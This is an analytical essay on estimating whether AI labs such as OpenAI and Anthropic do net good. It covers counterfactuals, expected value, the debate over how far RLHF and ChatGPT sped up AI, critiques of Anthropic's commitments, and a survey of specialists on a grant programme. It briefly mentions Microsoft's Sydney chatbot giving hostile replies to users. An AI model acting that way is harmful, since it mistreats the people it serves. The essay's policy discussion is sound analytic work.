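# Estimating an AI lab's net impact when the evidence is thin

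## What it means to estimate an AI lab's net impact

An AI lab's *net impact* is the difference between how things go with the lab and how they would have gone without it, counting both benefits and harms. An AI lab here means a company that develops the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. People act on some view of whether a lab does more good than harm when they decide where to work, what to fund or which rules to support, and they disagree sharply about Anthropic.

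Much of the difficulty is in working out the *counterfactual*, the world that would have existed without the lab. *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* (Davis, 2026) repeats an example from Anthropic's October 2026 report on its public benefit. A team with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers in Burkina Faso into digital dashboards, which flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. How much of that counts towards Anthropic's net impact depends on whether the team would otherwise have picked another tool or gone on with paper. If a rival's model would have done the same job a month later, Anthropic's contribution is that the warning came a month earlier. The same applies to harms. If a criminal uses Claude for an attack that another model would have supported just as well, most of the damage would have happened anyway.

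### One history and no comparison world

Medicine has the same problem on a smaller scale. Van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who would live four more years on the standard treatment and one year after a new surgery. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors see that she lives four years, but they never learn that she would have lived only one after the surgery.

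Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He writes the effect of a treatment *t* on a unit *u*, relative to a control *c*, as

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u),

where Y is the outcome of interest and the unit may be a person, a household or a plot of land. An observer can see Y_t(u) or Y_c(u) but never both, so nobody can observe the difference.

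There are two standard ways around this. One is to assume that things would otherwise have stayed as they were. For example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the flick caused it, because lights do not usually come on by themselves. The other is to average over many units. Doctors give some patients the surgery and others the standard treatment, then compare the groups' average outcomes. This estimates E(Y_t) − E(Y_c), although the effect on each patient remains unknown. Holland stresses that both methods rest on untestable assumptions.

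Comparing the AI industry before and after a lab's founding reveals little about the lab's impact, because the industry would have changed without it. Averaging over many cases doesn't work either, because there is only one world to observe. Comparing labs with each other is also unreliable, because they influence each other. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), notes that Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, a set of rules for handling more dangerous models, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar frameworks within the following year. If so, these rivals can't serve as an untreated control group. Anthropic's good influence would make it look less distinctive, because its competitors' conduct would also improve.

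Most of the effect also lies in the future. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in August 2026 that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). The largest feared harm has not happened either. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. In the online discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, an early investor in Anthropic said that a world without that investment did not seem obviously better, and that the difference might still become apparent. So anyone who estimates a lab's net impact has to forecast both what will happen with the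 lab and what would have happened without it.

### Without the lab, but in which world?

Holland points out that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. "Without the lab" can describe several different worlds, and the choice between them can change whether the lab's net impact is positive or negative.

If the lab vanished today, the effects of its past work would remain, including the research it has published, the practices its rivals have copied and any speed it has added to the race. Those effects are the same in both worlds, so they cancel out. The comparison covers only what the lab would do from now on, against what others would do with its customers, chips and staff. Carlsmith makes a version of this comparison and feels worse about the current AI landscape without Anthropic than with it. He adds in a footnote that one has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff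 might be doing instead. In another, he says such thought experiments might be misleading partly because Anthropic attracts safety-minded researchers. Those people would still exist without the company, and some of them might do more good elsewhere.

If the comparison is with a world where nobody ever founded the lab, the estimate must also cover the lab's whole past, and the estimator has to make up years of history. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* does this for the field at large, imagining a world where Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, never talked to the people who went on to lead DeepMind and OpenAI. The post replies to people who blame figures like him for speeding up AI. Its author thinks they wrongly assume the companies would have cared about safety anyway, but is also wary of reasoning from fiction.

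Anthropic's justification rests on a counterfactual. The company believes that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, and that safety-focused developers should therefore be at the frontier, as Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) reports. A column in Mint, *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, calls this logic unfalsifiable. That is fair insofar as nobody can directly observe what would have happened without Anthropic, but it also applies to many critics' belief that the AI race would have been slower.

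Invented figures show how much these two comparisons can differ. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is now 10%. If nobody had founded the lab, there would have been less of a race and the chance would be 9%. If the lab closed today, its safety work would stop but the race would continue, and the chance would be 10.5%. The lab has raised the risk by one percentage point compared with never existing, but it lowers the risk by half a point compared with closing now. A historian judging the founders needs the first figure, and a regulator considering whether to shut the lab down needs the second.

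Another option is to assume that the company doesn't exist and its staff work for rivals. The engineers who make models more capable would still be doing that, so the lab's contribution to the speed of the field shrinks towards zero. The remaining impact comes from whatever is particular to the organisation, such as its governance, its lobbying and its willingness to delay a product. If the staff would instead have gone to governments, universities or non-profit research groups, the lab has sped up the field a good deal and also drawn talent away from the bodies that could check it. I expect this assumption to matter a lot in most estimates, and people rarely state it.

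A job-seeker faces a different question, which is what impact one more employee would have. 80,000 Hours think that a role aimed at safety or security can reduce risk even if the company as a whole adds to it. They also reject the argument that taking a harmful job does not matter because someone else would do it anyway. A job offer is evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, and the companies' high salaries suggest that they are short of talent. An anonymous adviser they quote calculates that one extra researcher adds 1/6,000 to the field, based on the roughly 6,000 authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. The adviser adds that this argument does not hold for big actors such as significant labs or funders, so a lab's impact cannot be calculated by multiplying one employee's. Carlsmith writes that a new employee by default strengthens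 whatever direction the institution is already taking, but that the person's own work can outweigh this effect. He therefore does not base his decision about working at a company solely on its net impact.

Some disagreements that sound like disputes about a lab's net impact are about what standard to hold it to. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a lab can be the best of the available alternatives and still fall short of what the situation demands. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, with present knowledge, but he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own. These two views are compatible because the wiser world is a standard for judging labs, not a forecast of what would happen if one of them closed.

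### Size and sign

*Sign uncertainty* means not knowing whether an effect is good or bad on balance. An estimator can be fairly sure of an effect's sign and still be unsure of its size. A *90% interval* helps to distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty. It is a range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For example, an interval of 2 to 12 leaves a 5% chance that the true value is below 2 and a 5% chance that it is above 12.

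Suppose one analyst estimates that a lab lowers the risk of catastrophe by between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. The top of the range is thirty times the bottom, but a funder who accepts it has good reason to support the lab. Another analyst's range runs from a reduction of half a point to an increase of half a point. This range is much narrower, but the funder can't tell from it whether to help the lab or oppose it.

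The range of estimates for a lab's net impact can easily include both negative and positive values, because net impact is the difference between benefits and harms that are both large and uncertain. If the benefits are between 2 and 8 on some scale and the harms are between 1 and 7, the net impact could be anywhere from −5 to +7. Even if research then showed that the benefits were exactly 5, the net impact could still be anywhere from −2 to +4.

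The same piece of work can also have both benefits and harms. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their outputs. It has helped developers control their models, but it has arguably also sped up the whole field. People disagree about whether that speedup is good or bad. Faster progress leaves less time for safety work, but slower progress may let computing power accumulate, so that the last and most dangerous advances come quickly. Measuring more precisely how much a lab sped up the field therefore won't show whether its net impact is good or bad if the estimator hasn't decided whether the speedup itself is good or bad.

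Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is net positive in expectation but says he is less sure of this than he would like to be. The investor in *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried* could not recall another field where people worry that a start-up might be net negative, and said such doubts make it harder to raise money.

### Why "probably good" and "good in expectation" differ

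The *expected value* of an action is the average of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A coin flip that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 5. The median is the middle outcome, with half of the probability on either side of it, and it can have the opposite sign from the expected value.

Take a project with a 90% chance of a gain of 1 and a 10% chance of a loss of 20. Its median outcome is +1. Its expected value is

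0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1.

Two people can agree about every number and both be right when one calls a project probably good and the other calls it harmful in expectation. People arguing about AI labs can easily mistake these claims for a disagreement, because many think that the most likely outcomes are good and that the bad ones, though less likely, are enormous.

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing the inputs of an estimate, one or several at a time, to see which alter the conclusion. In this example, doubling the gain or halving the loss still leaves the expected value slightly below zero, but cutting the chance of the loss from 10% to 4% raises it to +0.16. The expected value is zero when the chance of the loss is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Two experts who put that chance at 4% and 6% would therefore reach opposite conclusions, and it is hard to think of evidence that would show which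 expert is right.

A 90% interval can leave out the outcome that matters most. If a lab has a 96% chance of a net impact of +1 and a 4% chance of −30, the expected value is −0.24, but the median and both ends of the interval are +1. The interval excludes the lowest 5% of the probability distribution, which contains the entire 4% chance of a loss.

### What a number adds, and what it can conceal

Nobody can measure the counterfactual, so the inputs have to come largely from judgement. *Expert elicitation* is a structured way to get numerical judgements, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject. For example, an analyst might put the same written question about stolen AI models to ten security researchers separately and ask each for a 90% interval. *Aggregation* then combines the experts' estimates into one number or distribution, and the rule used can determine whether the result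 is a rise or a fall. If three experts put a lab's effect on catastrophic risk at −1, −0.5 and +4 percentage points, the median is a fall of 0.5 points and the mean is a rise of about 0.8.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and results. A forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the truth about nine times in ten, and a forecaster whose intervals contain it only six times in ten is overconfident. Nobody ever observes the true value of a lab's net impact, so an analyst can check experts' calibration only on related questions that do get answers. A *pre-registered estimate* makes this check harder to evade because its author records it publicly, with its method and the rule for judging it, before the result is known. For example, a critic might publish a 70% forecast that two rivals will copy a lab's new safety policy within a year, along with a test of what counts as copying.

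The main argument for putting numbers on a lab's net impact is that they expose assumptions to criticism. Carlsmith recalls that his team at Open Philanthropy wanted readers who did not trust its staff to be able to follow the reasoning and either be persuaded or say where it went wrong. The team took as its model GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its cost-effectiveness reasoning. Carlsmith's own verdict on Anthropic is harder to engage with in this way. He judges that the good the company is placed to do outweighs the harm from its part in the race, but he does not estimate the size of either. Without at least rough figures, a reader who disagrees cannot tell whether he overestimates the good or underestimates the harm.

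Readers may mistake the figure for a measurement. The decimal in −1.1 comes from multiplication and doesn't reflect how well anyone knows the inputs. People quote the central number and drop the range, or read the range as support for what they already believed. A single figure also leaves out moral objections that don't depend on the total. Carlsmith, for example, holds that no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk on everyone alive, and a favourable expected value would not answer that objection.

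Readers also can't tell from a number what interests its source has. Many of the people who know a lab best own part of it, and Carlsmith accepts that his equity in Anthropic could distort his incentives. An Anthropic employee who replied to him thought that equity accounted for only a tiny fraction of the pressure on their judgement, and named social environment and a stable, high-status job among the other sources. If that is right, excluding only shareholders from a panel of experts would leave most of the bias in place.

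## Existing estimates of what OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Few people have put numbers on how much OpenAI or Anthropic changed the course of AI. The most detailed attempt comes from a debate about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. Paul Christiano, who had led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), about two months after ChatGPT came out.

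Christiano argued that safety researchers learn more by building a basic method and watching where it fails than by speculating, and that companies would soon have adopted RLHF or a substitute anyway. Critics replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success and that ChatGPT had set off a race. The two main participants expressed their claims in dollars and then in weeks, so readers can see where they disagree.

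### How $10 billion became a few weeks

The $10 billion figure came from a critic whom Christiano calls Oliver. He guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra research investment would have, because it raised OpenAI's valuation and pushed Google and Microsoft into an arms race. Christiano found this unreasonable because many other things also affect AI investment, such as Google's decisions and the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If each got credit on this scale, he argued, the total would far exceed the variation to be explained.

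Oliver answered that he meant investment across the whole industry, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023. He guessed that it varies by about 50% from year to year and that new products account for about half of the variation:

$200–500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50–125 billion.

ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that, which seemed plausible to him for the most successful AI product so far. Christiano then found a flaw in his own objection, which is that the variances of independent causes add up but their effect sizes do not. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, its variance is 100² = 10,000. A hundred independent causes could each contribute 10² = 100 to that variance, so each could have an effect of $10 billion without double counting.

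Christiano accepted the $10 billion once he understood how broadly Oliver was defining AI investment. It is 5% of $200 billion and 2% of $500 billion, so by this estimate ChatGPT had raised investment by 2–5%. He guessed that an increase of this size could bring AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He gave no formula, but if progress were proportional to spending, 2–5% more spending for a year would add 1 to 2.6 weeks of progress, and diminishing returns would reduce that. Overall, he thought that ChatGPT's release had probably brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

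Oliver's own estimate was 8–16 weeks. He thought each dollar that ChatGPT attracted did three to five times as much to hasten AGI as other AI spending, because more of that money went directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Oliver's estimate was higher because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than anyone could tell at the time, and because he expected the extra money to lead to further increases in total investment.

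So the two men agree on the amount of money but disagree about how much each dollar hastens AGI. Oliver had long guessed that money for AI applications hastens AGI a tenth as much as money for AGI research. To illustrate with invented shares, if 10% of ordinary AI spending goes to AGI research and the rest to applications, an average dollar hastens AGI 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 times as much as a dollar of AGI research. If half of the money that ChatGPT attracted went to AGI research, the figure for that money is 0.55, or 2.9 times as high. Investigators with access to company budgets could estimate these shares, although the factor of ten would still be a guess.

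Another commenter thought Oliver's total was too high. At $50 billion a year, each of the four big technology companies would be paying for some 55,000 extra staff, but they employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each. He suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together. Adding Oliver's $100 billion for start-ups and other new organisations gives a total of $150 billion, which raises ChatGPT's share to 6.7%, though this change matters much less than the multiplier.

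### How much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF

These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only one part of it. Oliver credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least four to eight weeks on his numbers. Christiano thought OpenAI could have achieved much the same by training the model on good example conversations. He thought ChatGPT became popular because it was easy for the public to use and because people had not noticed how good language models had become, which they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He had also seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained on written examples and its successor trained with RLHF, which showed modest differences.

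Soon afterwards, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Oliver believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he called the result economically unviable. Christiano thought Microsoft had just done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier OpenAI and Google models without RLHF did not. Oliver offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more example conversations and no RLHF, its failures would still be far worse than ChatGPT's. That is a real prediction, though he did not say how to measure "far worse".

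Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, someone other than Christiano might have developed it. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and he thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Oliver was unimpressed because Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had convinced him that it removed a commercial bottleneck. Oliver wanted to see RLHF teams that had no connection with Christiano's, but the only other capabilities-focused lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. His point about evidence seems right to me, because if the likely replacement shares the original researcher's friends and motives, his willingness to do the work is weak evidence of what strangers would have done.

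A third commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner has effects even if it is bound to happen, and that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits. But he admitted that the benefits were replaceable too. Most of the more ambitious safety methods he had hoped to build on top of RLHF did not work well on models the size of GPT-3. He had underestimated the model size these methods needed by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could perhaps have worked on something else and let other people develop RLHF in the meantime.

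Christiano later guessed, very roughly, that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by several days. He thought this put him among the hundred people who had sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten. He also estimated that he had contributed a few tenths of a percent of the progress in those years. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

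The dispute was about more than the number of weeks. Christiano did not think that waking the world up to AI a week earlier did serious harm, partly because so few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018. He also preferred that powerful AI arrive after a gradual rise in spending rather than a sudden jump. Oliver worried more that Microsoft and Google had both committed to the race, which he expected to make regulation much harder. Another commenter expected regulation to become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and a frightened public might demand them. Nobody in the exchange estimated the size of the effect on regulation, though it could easily matter more than a few weeks either way.

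### What Anthropic's founders did before Anthropic

Christiano thought RLHF was a weaker argument against his record than the fact that people who cared about safety had helped train large language models at all. Remmelt Ellen, who once favoured supporting Anthropic and now regrets it, makes that second argument against the company's founders.

Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and he and several of his teammates later helped found Anthropic. In January 2020 he and other future Anthropic founders published research on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more data, computing power and size. Ellen argues that this work showed competitors what to pursue. He guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. He thinks their work on GPT and their founding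 of a competitor each sped up AI so much that nothing they did afterwards could make up for it.

His best evidence concerns Google. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but even after GPT-3 its head of AI research could not persuade executives to invest more heavily in them. They did so only because of ChatGPT. Ellen also doubts that Microsoft would have invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI without the rapid progress from GPT-1 to GPT-2. This makes some delay believable. But Google already had LaMDA, a conversational model, in early 2022 and was hesitating to release it. One success elsewhere could have quickly changed that, so the delay would have lasted "a few years" only if nobody else had such a success sooner.

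Ellen's few years can't be compared directly with Christiano's one to four weeks, because Ellen estimates how much sooner a popular chatbot arrived and Christiano estimates how much sooner AGI will arrive. If the supply of chips, for example, limits later progress, a chatbot could arrive three years early and bring AGI only a few months closer.

Another problem with using Ellen's argument to judge Anthropic is that it includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI released before Anthropic existed. Both would have happened without Anthropic, so they are not part of its net impact. They do count against OpenAI and Anthropic's founders, and they may be good evidence about how the founders behave. But only the part of the argument that starts in 2021 applies to Anthropic's net impact.

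An early investor in Anthropic replied that critics had the wrong counterfactual in mind. The investor wrote that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative worlds venture capitalists would have funded the company from the start. If so, sympathetic investors barely affected whether Anthropic existed, though they may have helped it recruit. This is a better defense of the investors than of the company, because Anthropic's effect on the race is the same whoever funded it.

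Another commenter thought that if everyone who worries about AI risk refuses to work on frontier models, the work will be left to people who worry less, and that this would do more damage than a small delay would prevent. Holden Karnofsky similarly thinks Anthropic's rivals would race without it. He rejects the idea that every lab would like to slow down and speeds up only to beat the others. Karnofsky knows the industry well, but he isn't neutral, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei.

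Ellen would reject these replies because he gives almost no weight to the labs' safety research. He doubts that any research would let people control AGI for long enough to be safe. On that view, any acceleration does harm with little benefit to offset it, so the exact number of years by which the labs sped up AGI hardly matters. People who think safety research might work do need to know how large the acceleration was.

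One less severe critic thinks that Amodei's work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic probably shortened the time to AGI significantly, but that Anthropic's current research shortens it only a little, because other labs are racing anyway. He sees more harm in the pressure Anthropic puts on OpenAI to release models with less testing, and in its talk of gaining a durable advantage, which may draw more companies and governments into the race. Someone could agree with Ellen about 2020 and still think that closing Anthropic today would achieve little.

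The Longterm Wiki's "Anthropic Impact Assessment Model" attributes an acceleration of 6–18 months (26–78 weeks) to Anthropic, well above Oliver's estimate for ChatGPT. Anyone defending that figure would have to say which milestone Anthropic brought forward, whether the founders' years at OpenAI count, and what the staff would have done otherwise. Counting GPT-3, or assuming that Anthropic's researchers would have left the field, could account for most of a range like this. The figure is not evidence about Anthropic without those choices and a derivation that readers can check.

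### Whether Anthropic would act when it counts

Carlsmith concedes part of Ellen's case in a footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he accepts that Anthropic's researchers have sped up AI in the past and mentions Amodei's work on the early GPT models. He still thinks the company is net positive in expectation, because a frontier lab is unusually well placed to study the most capable models and publish what it finds, demonstrate alarming model behaviour, set an example for the industry and argue for good regulation. At the right moment, it could also redirect its AI systems to safety research or raise the alarm.

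Some of these cost the company little and others could cost it a great deal. Carlsmith says he is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it doing the right thing at a crippling commercial price. He also thinks that it may one day need to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. His judgement can be written as

net impact = B + pG − H,

where B is the value of the good work that costs the company little, G is the value of the costly actions, p is the probability that the company takes them when it matters, and H is the harm from its part in the race. With invented values of 1 for B, 4 for G and 2 for H, the total is zero when p is 25%. It is +0.6 at 40% and −0.6 at 10%. Carlsmith gives no values, so a reader can't tell how much confidence in the company his conclusion needs. One reader thought that his post was a full justification for not working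 at Anthropic, and was amazed that he had concluded the opposite.

Mikhail Samin, another critic, argues that Anthropic is untrustworthy, which here means that p is low. He reports that two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and the former FTX executive Nishad Singh, left talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as pushing that frontier. Some employees have said that this was never an explicit commitment, only what the company was generally trying to do at the time. Carlsmith takes a middle position. He points out that Anthropic had made real sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier, so he thinks its reluctance was genuine but did not last. If Anthropic did make a promise and break it, he would think it less likely to keep others.

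Samin's evidence about written policy is easier to check. The October 2023 version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy committed the company to plan its finances so that it could pause training if necessary. Later versions dropped this commitment, and Samin says that Anthropic neither announced the change nor listed it in the record of revisions. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company also narrowed its protection against employees who might steal a model. Both changes made the policy easier to follow. I find the first more worrying, because Carlsmith's case depends on sacrifices like a pause.

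He also examines SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. Anthropic opposed letting the state act against a company before serious harm had occurred or was imminent. By Samin's count, legislators then granted five of the nine amendments Anthropic requested in full and three in part, but the company never formally supported the bill. He admits that Anthropic's final letter did more good than staying silent would have, and that other AI companies behaved worse. He attributes Anthropic's better conduct to its need to look good to its own staff. Parts of his account of the lobbying rely on anonymous sources, which readers cannot check.

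Samin argues from this record that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning about the world, their changes of mind should look like a random walk, sometimes towards more caution and sometimes towards less. Instead, they nearly always move towards less. The pattern is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a single discovery, such as that rivals would race regardless, could lead an honest company to relax several policies one after another. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to look at decisions where caution required a large sacrifice and competition was not a factor.

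Samin's conclusion is also conditional. He thinks that if the risk is close to what he believes it is, Anthropic does enormous net harm by speeding up AI. When he cites broken commitments as evidence, he compares Anthropic with what it promised, not with a world without it. Even an untrustworthy Anthropic might do less harm than its absence if its customers and researchers would otherwise go to companies he considers worse. He does not work through that case, but he does endorse a complaint by Joe Rogero, Joe Collman and another writer that Anthropic has never published a numerical estimate comparing the risk it causes with the risk it reduces.

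Anthropic's public defence has changed less than its policy. In 2026 Anthropic still based that defence on the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway, which does not provide the estimate Rogero and Collman want.

### Nobody asked independent experts

Nearly everyone in these disputes had a stake in the answer or a settled opinion. Christiano was judging his own work, Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic, and Oliver had been arguing about RLHF for two years. Readers discussing *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* noted that a warning about AI may be more credible from someone who could lose money by giving it. But outsiders struggle to tell which statements serve a company's interests, so there was also a case for having no financial tie.

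The participants also read one another's numbers before giving their own. Oliver gave his estimate of 8–16 weeks after seeing Christiano's one to four, and remarked that the two were not enormously far apart. The gap might have been wider or narrower if someone had asked them separately. Nobody put the question to a named panel that included people with no connection to either lab, such as economists who study how investment affects research. That would be feasible even for a question about harm, since 47 specialists surveyed about a grant programme were asked whether the programme would make things worse.

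Both men were estimating the *expected* speed-up, so "one to four weeks" is a range for an average, not a 90% interval for the speed-up itself. Oliver thought there was a small chance of a huge effect, so his 90% interval could have run from almost nothing to a year or more. Ellen's "at least a few years" has no upper limit, and Carlsmith and Samin give no range for Anthropic's impact.

Apart from Oliver's bet about Sydney, hardly anyone said what would change their mind. Samin asks Anthropic's employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave, but he names no result that would improve his view of the company. One employee, who replied to Ellen, had already written such a list before joining and added to it later. It includes a severe or wilful violation of the responsible scaling policy, and abolishing, without a good replacement, the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's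 directors. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, another commenter asked why the new version did not count as a violation. The company had followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so the answer depends on whether the employee meant the rules in force at the time or the promises in the original. The list would have settled this in advance if it had named the October 2023 version and someone outside the company to judge breaches of it.

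## A survey of 47 specialists on whether a grant programme would do harm

In late summer 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants for research on the risks of AI, asked 47 specialists whether a programme she was planning would do more harm than good. She published the results in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023). In an RFP (request for proposals), a funder describes the work it wants and invites researchers to apply.

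The programme would pay for better measurements of what large language models can do. Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in agents, which combine a language model with a program that carries out the actions the model selects, such as running a command, and returns the results to the model. Most tests at the time consisted of self-contained questions for chatbots. Open Philanthropy wanted some tasks that would take a professional a few hours or more, so that the results could give sceptics reason to worry or alarmed experts reason to relax, depending on how well agents did.

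Cotra expected this work to bring superhuman AI sooner. Good measurements might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers see which designs and training methods work best. She thought the benefits were larger, because the tests could convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and would let people tie precautions to what models can do.

### The unilateralist's curse

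Cotra worried that she might be the funder who most underestimated the harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem. If any one of several people can start a project alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, so harmful projects go ahead too often. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

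In their model, N people can each start a project whose true value is V*. Each person's estimate is V* plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. If V* is negative, the probability that a given person wrongly goes ahead is

p = 1 − F(−V*),

and the probability that at least one of the N people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

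If a harmful project has V* = −1 and errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, one person acting alone would start it about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody starts it rises to about 50% with four people and 58% with five. Everyone in the model wants what is best for all, and nobody is biased on average.

People who can't consult each other can compensate by requiring a higher estimate before they act. If the true values of projects also follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. If people can consult each other, they can vote. A majority vote in effect follows the median estimate, so one large overestimate can't decide the outcome. In the example with five people, a majority would wrongly approve the project only about 3% of the time.

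That 3% depends on the errors being independent. If the same bad argument has misled all five people, voting won't help. Giving each person a veto doesn't help either, because the most pessimistic person then decides and too many good projects are blocked. Cotra therefore wanted to know whether a majority of informed people, rather than just one, would want to stop the programme.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that historical cases may not support their advice. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against doing so. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. The objection matters most when a majority blocks something unusual and good, which did not happen here.

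Deciding who should vote is harder. The simplest rule is to poll everyone who could start the project, but this would skew the result towards approval, because people who thought the project a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. Cotra avoided this by choosing people for their knowledge of the subject. Bostrom and colleagues also consider including everyone the project would affect, which for AI would mean nearly everyone.

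### The questions and the replies

The 47 specialists were relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Cotra sent them a one-page discussion of the programme's risks and benefits, along with an optional four-page description of the projects she expected to fund. She then asked three multiple-choice or numerical questions, with space for comments.

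Cotra first asked the specialists for their instinct, before they thought deeply or deferred to others. They then rated how independent their views were on sharing information about AI capabilities, from 1 (almost entirely deferring to others) to 5 (a very well-developed view of their own). The main question was whether the programme would be positive or negative, all things considered, ignoring whatever else Cotra might do with her time and money.

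Thirty people replied. Sixteen had a positive first instinct and 14 did not, including 11 who felt torn. On the main question, 11 answered "positive", 14 "lean positive", 4 "no idea" and 1 "lean negative". Only five people gave an answer that wasn't positive or lean positive, so at least nine of the 14 without a positive instinct must have moved to one of those answers on reflection. They may have found Cotra's case convincing, thought of better arguments themselves or deferred to colleagues. Twenty-five of the 30 rated their independence at 4 or 5, which makes deference less likely, though people can misjudge where their opinions come from.

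Readers may overestimate the confidence behind the eleven firm votes, because Cotra asked respondents to judge their confidence relative to other debates about AI strategy. Someone who is never more than 55% confident on such questions could therefore choose the firmest answer at 55%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who answered "positive", explained that he was as confident as he ever gets about AI strategy, but still not confident that the programme was net positive. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do.

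The comments show that respondents' answers depended on details of the programme. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive if the money went to small runs, at under about $1 million, that fine-tuned an existing model, but thought a $5 million run training frontier models on a large variety of games would be bad. Jonathan Uesato, an AI researcher, was surer about tests of dangerous capabilities than about tests of general usefulness. Cotra could have asked for a separate vote on each version.

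Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, answered "no idea". He saw a good chance that the tests would miss the real dangers and create a false sense of security. Even if the tests worked, he did not think anyone had a workable plan for what to do once they revealed a dangerous model. He would have preferred the effort to go into hard limits on AI capabilities. His objection was more about the benefits than the acceleration, so people who agree with him could reject the programme even if it sped up AI only slightly.

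### The 17 people who did not reply

Seventeen of the 47 specialists did not answer. They may have been busy, or some may have disliked the programme and not wanted to say so to a major funder. Counting all 17 as against the programme, and then all 17 as in favour, gives the range of possible results.

| View of the programme | The 30 who replied | All 47, if the other 17 were negative | All 47, if the other 17 were positive |
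|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or leaning positive | 25 (83%) | 25 (53%) | 42 (89%) |
| No idea | 4 (13%) | 4 (9%) | 4 (9%) |
| Negative or leaning negative | 1 (3%) | 18 (38%) | 1 (2%) |

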